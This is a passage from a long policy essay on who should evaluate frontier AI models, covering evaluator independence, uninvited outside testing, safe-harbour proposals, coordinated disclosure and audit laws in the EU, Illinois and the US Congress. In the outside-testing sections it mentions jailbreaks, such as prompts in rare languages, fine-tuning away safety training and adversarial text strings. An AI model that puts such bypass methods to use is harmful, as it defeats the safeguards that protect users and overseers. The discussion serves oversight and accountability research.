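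This is close to the Gujarat system, and Anthropic has said that pooled funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. But the sums look small for evaluators who work inside companies all year, since Anthropic's planned investment in its work with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. A voluntary fund would also have few contributors, so it might hesitate to upset one that could leave. Fixing contributions several years ahead would help with this problem.

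The fund could draw evaluators at random from the teams qualified for each job. A lottery among all evaluators might send biologists to study a company's computer security, because AI evaluators are less interchangeable than pollution auditors. The fund could let the company object only for stated reasons, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest. If only one team is qualified, at least the fund's staff would choose it, rather than the company doing so.

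Cooling-off periods, which bar evaluators from taking certain jobs for a time, can reduce the temptation to please a future employer. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include such periods. The effect of a cooling-off period depends heavily on which jobs it covers. A ban on joining the assessed company's rivals protects its secrets, but may worsen the conflict of interest by leaving that company as one of the few AI developers the evaluator can still join. To protect independence, the ban has to cover the assessed company too.

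Reuters says the companies discussed barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. This would make the companies' secrets safer, but a small organisation may end up depending on one company for most of its access. The companies could apply the rule to individual staff and let the organisation send separate teams to different developers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest moving evaluators to another company after a set period, which would limit this dependence. In Gujarat, however, auditors had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports.

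Publishing the contracts would take little effort. Readers could then see who chose the evaluator, what the company could cut and whether it could end the work early. Transluce's account of its terms already shows some of this. Publication wouldn't remove anyone's reason to be lenient, but it might stop companies from quietly favouring whichever evaluator accepts the tightest restrictions, especially if evaluators agreed on minimum terms and refused to work without them.

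A second auditor could repeat part of the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The colleges never directly audited the plants in the experiment, so they had no clients there to please. In AI, a university team with the same access could confirm that the first evaluator ran the tests she described and quoted the transcripts fairly. It could also read the uncut report and say whether the company's redactions changed the overall impression. The OpenAI Foundation committee will see Transluce's uncut findings, but it isn't an outsider. A second team would be less useful for deciding whether a model is safe, because two honest evaluators can disagree about that.

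It may be possible to check AI evaluators without an agreed measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An independent body could do the same by giving evaluators models with faults it had planted, like the hidden goal in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. It could then direct more work to evaluators who found the planted faults and didn't report faults that weren't there. The evaluators would have to be unable to tell these models from real ones, or they might search hard only when they knew they were being checked. The test would also measure only how well they find the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

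## Can outsiders test AI systems without the company's permission?

Academics, journalists, security researchers and ordinary users can test a product on sale without asking the company. Unlike the evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic invite in, they don't have to negotiate what they may see and publish, and the company can't drop them from its next project or edit their reports. But they see only what a customer sees, and their tests may break the company's rules.

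### Public products and open weights

Anyone with an account can send requests to a chatbot and publish the replies. Such tests can prove that the chatbot does something harmful, but they can seldom prove that it doesn't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many faults that outsiders found in products already on sale. Some researchers got past a model's refusals by writing in languages that were rare in its training data. Others removed a model's safety training by using the retraining service that its developer offered to customers.

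Outsiders who test an AI system without the company's permission can't see the training data, the company's own test results or what other customers do with the product. Conversations with a chatbot aren't public, as social media posts often are. An outsider may therefore show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice without knowing how many people have received it.

Outsiders can do much more with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. A researcher can run a copy on her own computer, where no company can close her account or replace the model halfway through the study. She can also study its internal workings and retrain it. Her findings may also apply to closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made models obey harmful requests, and some also worked on commercial chatbots.

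Outsiders can study open-weight models most closely, but these are usually not the most capable, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 suggest. A downloaded model also lacks the filters and monitoring that a company puts around its own product, so customers may not encounter the same faults.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known uninvited test of commercial AI, examined programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold these programs as online services. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the same photographs to all three services, as any customer could.

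The researchers first had to build a suitable test, because about 80% of the people in one existing collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and typical skin colour differed greatly between the African and European countries. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

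The programs misclassified between 6.3% and 12.1% of faces overall. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

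Gebru worked at Microsoft when "Gender Shades" came out, and Microsoft's program had done best overall in its test. This was a conflict of interest, but the paper described the test in enough detail for others to rebuild it from public photographs.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

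| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test fell from about 56 to about 4. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for this group, compared with the auditors' 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

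### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group for the companies named in the first audit, *Gender Shades*, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and we can't tell how much they had improved since. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, it would have improved almost as much as Microsoft did. The researchers also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos had therefore also had a chance to react to that audit.

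The companies named in the audit provide better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. All three companies improved most on the group the audit had singled out, although that group also had the most room for improvement. The audit probably sped up the changes at IBM and Microsoft, but the comparison can't show by how much.

It also cannot separate the effect of public naming from the effect of a private warning. IBM already had new results when Buolamwini presented the study in February 2018, so it must have started work before the newspapers named it. But IBM also knew by then that the study would become public.

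The improvement may also have been narrow, because a company that read the paper could have tuned its program to similar portraits. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two pictures show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

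### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

Buolamwini and Gebru sent ordinary photographs to a service built to receive them, but people who test chatbots often have to ask for things the developer forbids. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned much of this testing in their terms of service, and could close testers' accounts or sue them.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work, and the company suspended him repeatedly without warning. Midjourney also said in its terms that if a customer's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

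Longpre and colleagues report that such rules push researchers towards milder topics and make them share findings only with friends. They base this on their own experience and informal conversations, and concede that this evidence leaves out people who never started such research. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. We therefore can't tell how much research the rules have prevented.

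Testers also risk being sued under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law applies to tricking a chatbot. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's tests amounted to hacking.

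In 2022 the Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for racial bias, for example, may not count as security research.

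Lawmakers have not closed this gap. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but has not done the same for AI safety researchers. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected a request to exempt research on generative AI from Section 1201. The European Union now requires software makers to have a procedure for handling vulnerability reports, but this doesn't by itself protect the people who send them.

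### A safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith. It would treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive the terms of service that forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would hear appeals and would restore any account it had closed unfairly.

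In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the promise, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Some companies already made narrower promises to security researchers, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues rightly object to that condition, because it would let a company withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

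A promise not to sue is most useful to people who, unlike the Data Colada bloggers, couldn't raise the money for a long legal defence. However, it would not protect researchers from criminal charges or let them see anything that customers can't.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from its terms, and to support them if someone else sues. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement did not name any AI developer that had adopted the safe harbour.

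CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network and may use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic tells researchers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw and to notify the company before publishing. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Neither company's embedded assessments help people who test its systems without an invitation.

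Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those policies usually covered attacks that copy a model by querying it (90%), but seldom covered jailbreaks (27%) or false statements (17%). Bug bounties have similar gaps. Google's AI programme pays for reports of some attacks but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere, and Anthropic's bounty for safety flaws was open only to people it had invited.

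### Why developers hesitate

A researcher who asks a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe in 500 different ways sends much the same messages as a terrorist would. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for such requests, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If its staff recognise 90% of the researchers and mistake 2% of the others for researchers, they will exempt 90 researchers and 198 people who may mean harm.

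Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and give them access that the company can trace. This would make the researchers much easier to recognise, but it would replace the old gatekeepers with new ones, and an artist with no university post might struggle to get approval.

Publishing a flaw can also help people exploit it. ISED advises evaluators to send the details of a jailbreak only to developers and trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to give the public a general description. That is sensible for dangerous material, but readers then can't check the claim, and a company could more easily dismiss the critic who made it.

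### Ninety days to fix it

Security researchers deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and keeps the details secret until an agreed date, while the maker prepares a fix. The delay protects users, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. Buolamwini and Gebru followed a similar procedure when they gave the three companies advance notice.

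This procedure suits many flaws in AI products because they are ordinary software flaws, such as a faulty login page, that engineers can correct. At the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon estimated that secure programming would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

A flaw in the model itself is harder to fix than a software bug, because there is no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can train the model to refuse one jailbreak, but a slightly different wording may still work. The developer may also change the model without telling anyone, and a researcher who reported a flaw then can't reproduce it.

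One flaw may also affect many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Someone who wanted to warn every affected company had to fill in many different forms, which ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports.

In 2025 several of the same researchers had proposed standard flaw reports, broader bounties and a way to reach every affected developer. FLARE-AI provides a standard report and a way to send it to developers, but not the bounties. After consulting 49 experts, the team built a form with six required answers that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. The form doesn't accept reports involving child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime, and instead directs people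 to the proper authorities. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, but the team had not yet measured whether the system gets flaws fixed sooner.

Warning more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. The developer of an open-weight model also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, however long the deadline is. In such cases, a researcher could publish how often an attack works but keep the text that triggers it secret, even after the 90 days are over.

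## Who should evaluate the most capable AI systems, and should it be compulsory?

Outsiders who test AI products without permission can't see a developer's unreleased models, and the evaluators who do see them need the developer's invitation. A law could give evaluators a right of access, but lawmakers would then have to decide who the evaluators should be. The main candidates are government institutes, private auditors licensed by the government, and evaluators chosen by the developer.

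| | Government institute | Licensed private auditor | Evaluator chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on secret subjects such as weapons, but can't match industry salaries | Can pay more, but few firms have done this work | The developer can pick the most skilled team and help it |
| Access | Whatever the law grants, which is often nothing | Whatever the law grants | Whatever the developer agrees to |
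| Independence | From the company, but not from politicians | Depends on who picks and pays, and on how easily the auditor could lose its licence | Weak, because the developer can choose someone else next time |
| Openness | The government can keep results secret | The law can require a public report, usually with redactions | Depends on the contract |
| Cost | Falls on taxpayers, unless the industry pays a levy | Falls on developers | Falls on developers, or on the evaluator's donors |

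### Government institutes

The best argument for public evaluators comes from other dangerous industries. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems and concluded that public bodies should take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model, because the information is sensitive and a developer's safety claims are expensive to check. They thought private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and reviews of a company's security and management. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for its share of the work, as it does for nuclear safety.

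The main objection is that government testers answer to politicians. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put a new executive order into effect. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, who expected CAISI to go on testing models and working with other agencies. The quality of its tests may therefore not have suffered, but the public would not have learned the results during the pause.

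The executive order invites companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, but they can offer less time or none. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 30 days would be generous by comparison.

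The White House has not published the testing framework it drew up under the order. In a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) writes that officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August and that it includes a classified threshold. Secrecy may be justified, since publishing a threshold for dangerous hacking ability could reveal what the government knows about hacking. But if a company releases a model without government tests, outsiders can't tell whether the framework called for them.

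The UK AI Security Institute has published more about its methods than most evaluators, but a company can still refuse it access, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026. Even if Parliament made the institute's tests compulsory, Britain's main threat against an American developer would be to bar its model from the British market, which would also hurt British customers.

### Regulatory markets

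Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think neither governments nor companies can do this work well alone, because governments lack the expertise and move too slowly, and companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose a market in regulation.

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
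2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires each AI developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them.
4. The government monitors the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators could pay salaries closer to the industry's and would have a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking. But developers would choose their own regulator and might pick the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of regulators losing their licences to prevent this.

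The earlier example of the $1 million contracts shows how that threat could work. In it, an honest but harsh report cost the evaluator $4 million in expected revenue. If she has ten such clients, each worth $9 million in future contracts, her licence is worth about $90 million. She would then lose money on average by writing a lenient report if it carried more than about a 4.4% chance of losing her the licence (4 ÷ 90).

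The threat of losing a licence will deter evaluation firms from writing lenient reports only if the government detects such reports often enough. If it waits for a catastrophe to expose them, the penalty will come too late and may seem too unlikely to deter anyone. The government may also hesitate to revoke a licence when only two or three firms hold one.

Financial auditing gives some idea of what to expect from AI auditing. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the board's staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these auditors had detailed standards, decades of practice and an inspector who might check their work, and AI auditors have much less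 of all three.

### Would audits protect the largest companies?

Some opponents of compulsory audits fear that the audits would shield the leading developers from competition. A $10 million annual audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

European privacy law shows that the fear is reasonable. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked websites' use of outside technology firms when the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Websites initially used about 15% fewer firms and tended to keep the biggest, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. By the end of the year, they were using as many firms as before.

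Those rules covered small firms as well as large ones. Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers from audits, as both American measures below do. Audits can also help newcomers, because a bank may trust an unknown developer's model after a respected auditor has examined it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants audits to match the risks so that smaller firms can afford them. Her company sells AI audits, so she would gain from a market that includes small firms.

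### Bias audits in New York

New York City has made one kind of AI audit compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

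For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. A company can say that its recruiters weigh the software's score against other factors, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

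Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad ratio also has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fines start at no more than $500.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

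Part of the failure is specific to hiring. A city has many thousands of employers, and a job applicant seldom knows what software rejected her. Frontier developers are few and well known, so a regulator can list them, but it would still need staff to read the audits and check some of them.

### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. As with frontier AI, this covers only a few large companies. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

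Most platforms published their first audit reports in late November 2024, so this law did at least produce audits. Large accounting firms did most of them and reported some failures to comply.

Auditors had more trouble with the broadest duties. A platform must assess whether its service creates "systemic risks", for example to elections or to children's health, and take reasonable and effective steps against them. No settled standard defines how much is enough, so auditors started from benchmarks that the platforms supplied, which makes it easier for a platform to pass by setting itself modest goals. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters that the European Commission was investigating, where readers most needed an independent opinion.

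The Commission doesn't wait for an audit before investigating a platform. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before X's first audit was due. The audits give officials a yearly account of each platform, but this fine still depended on an investigation by officials with legal powers.

### Europe's code for frontier models

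The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than either of these laws in one respect. Its signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, will test the models themselves for each serious risk they may pose.

The code lets a developer skip outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already met the code's conditions. The second is when the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer initially decides whether either applies.

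Developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. If there are none, the developer must explain why. The public may see only a summary, and only if the developer considers publishing one necessary to reduce the risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, and Meta declined to in 2025. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, binds everyone who sells general-purpose AI models in the EU. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and signing the code is the simplest way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU therefore has a public evaluator with a legal right of access to models, which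 neither Britain nor the United States has.

### Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California already requires these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but neither state requires an audit.

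The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The audits apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it handles the risk of catastrophes such as an attack or accident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

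The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have relevant expertise and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, as in Gujarat's ordinary system, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read that material on the premises and forbid it to take notes.

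The audit mostly checks whether the company did what it said. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have every new model tested by outsiders for three months, and another promises to consider outside testing when appropriate. The first could fail its audit after two months of outside testing, while the second could pass without any. The act requires each framework to cover ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it largely lets developers decide how strict their commitments are. Illinois may therefore have the same problem as the Digital Services Act.

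Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to redact heavily, but also to fix problems before the audit.

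The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, and for each later one up to $3 million. Anthropic will spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, so a company that cared only about money might prefer the fine to a thorough evaluation. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits would probably matter more than the fine.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the Illinois audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It has two levels of outside checking, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

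A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion spent on AI, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Because both definitions require revenue as well as spending, a company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would face neither requirement, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

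The verification organisations resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Under the published text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant for a licence must submit its proposed methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier would therefore have a good reason to document the problems it finds.

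These organisations would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which goes beyond checking compliance. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet reliably tell those two chances apart for a new model. A licensed verifier could give an estimate, but Cotra's objection that the science is too young would fully apply to it.

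The bill gives the government stronger powers than Illinois does. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must, within 72 hours, tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can then temporarily restrict the model. Fines for skipping the checks can reach $1 million per violation per day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

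In return, states could no longer impose their own audit, transparency or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law as one of the targets. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the same sponsors' June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The summary of the July bill mentions no time limit.

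OpenAI supports the proposal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It already works with outside assessors, so a rule that makes its rivals do the same would burden it relatively little, and a single federal law would be simpler to follow than several state ones. The company may also think the audits are worthwhile. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but says oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

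The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The White House Accord

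Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and prefers to let the companies police themselves. On September 29, 2026, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the other three layers.

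The administration announced no way to enforce this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also said the models were so complex that it was hard to bring in somebody to examine them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety.

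A better argument for voluntary arrangements is that they move faster than legislation. METR had found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring two months before the Illinois senate voted, and no Illinois audit will begin before 2028. Developers and evaluators can also try different terms and change them within weeks, while a law might lock in methods that soon stop working. The main objection is that a developer can stop cooperating at any time, and will be most tempted to when it expects an evaluator to find something serious.

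On December 3, the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company will set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have their board committees review compliance.

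The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear what they will examine. In September their task was to assess whether a company's controls work, but "monitor model safety" could mean more than that or much less.

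Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. OpenAI counts its four limited assessment projects towards the accord, while Anthropic could presumably point to Accenture's team, which has much wider access. The published commitments also don't require anyone to release a report.

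An auditor quoted in the summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors gain from rules that create work for them, but Brundage and colleagues also expect this undercutting. The signatories could fix part of the problem themselves by adopting an existing standard such as AEF-1 and publishing their contracts.

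| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders check | Who picks them | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use by companies that signed, with fines possible under the AI Act | Serious risks from each model, with two exceptions | The developer | A summary, where necessary |
| Illinois act | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the act and its own framework | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
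| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Compliance, and for the largest developers whether risks are acceptable | The developer, from licensed firms for the second check | A redacted compliance report |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Whether internal controls work | The developer | Not specified |

### What a law could require now

All four arrangements let the developer pick its evaluator, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that this is one of the most important things to change. A law could instead let a regulator assign evaluators from a list of qualified teams. The FRONTIER Act's licensing office could do this with little extra administration, because it would already have judged who is qualified.

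Compulsory access and publication are much easier to justify than compulsory approval. Lawmakers can require a company to open its records to an evaluator and publish the findings, even while researchers still disagree about what the findings mean. Also requiring the evaluator to certify that a model's benefits outweigh its risks would demand a judgement that nobody can yet support well, and a developer could use a favourable judgement to defend itself after an accident.

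Compulsory access also has drawbacks. More people would see secrets that other countries would like to steal, and skilled evaluators would spend time on companies that pose little risk. These are reasons to cover only the few most advanced developers and to have public staff with security clearance run the most sensitive tests. They don't seem strong enough to justify letting companies decide whether to grant access, because a developer whose own staff are worried about its model has the most to gain from refusing.

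Someone also has to check the work of those who evaluate companies. New York's comptroller learned how badly the city had enforced its law by re-examining the same 32 companies. Illinois officials would find that harder, because under the act they receive only a redacted copy of each audit report, and if they ask for more, the company can still make the same kinds of redaction. The legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes, since it exempted those reports from public-records requests. It could amend the act before 2028 to guarantee officials that access.
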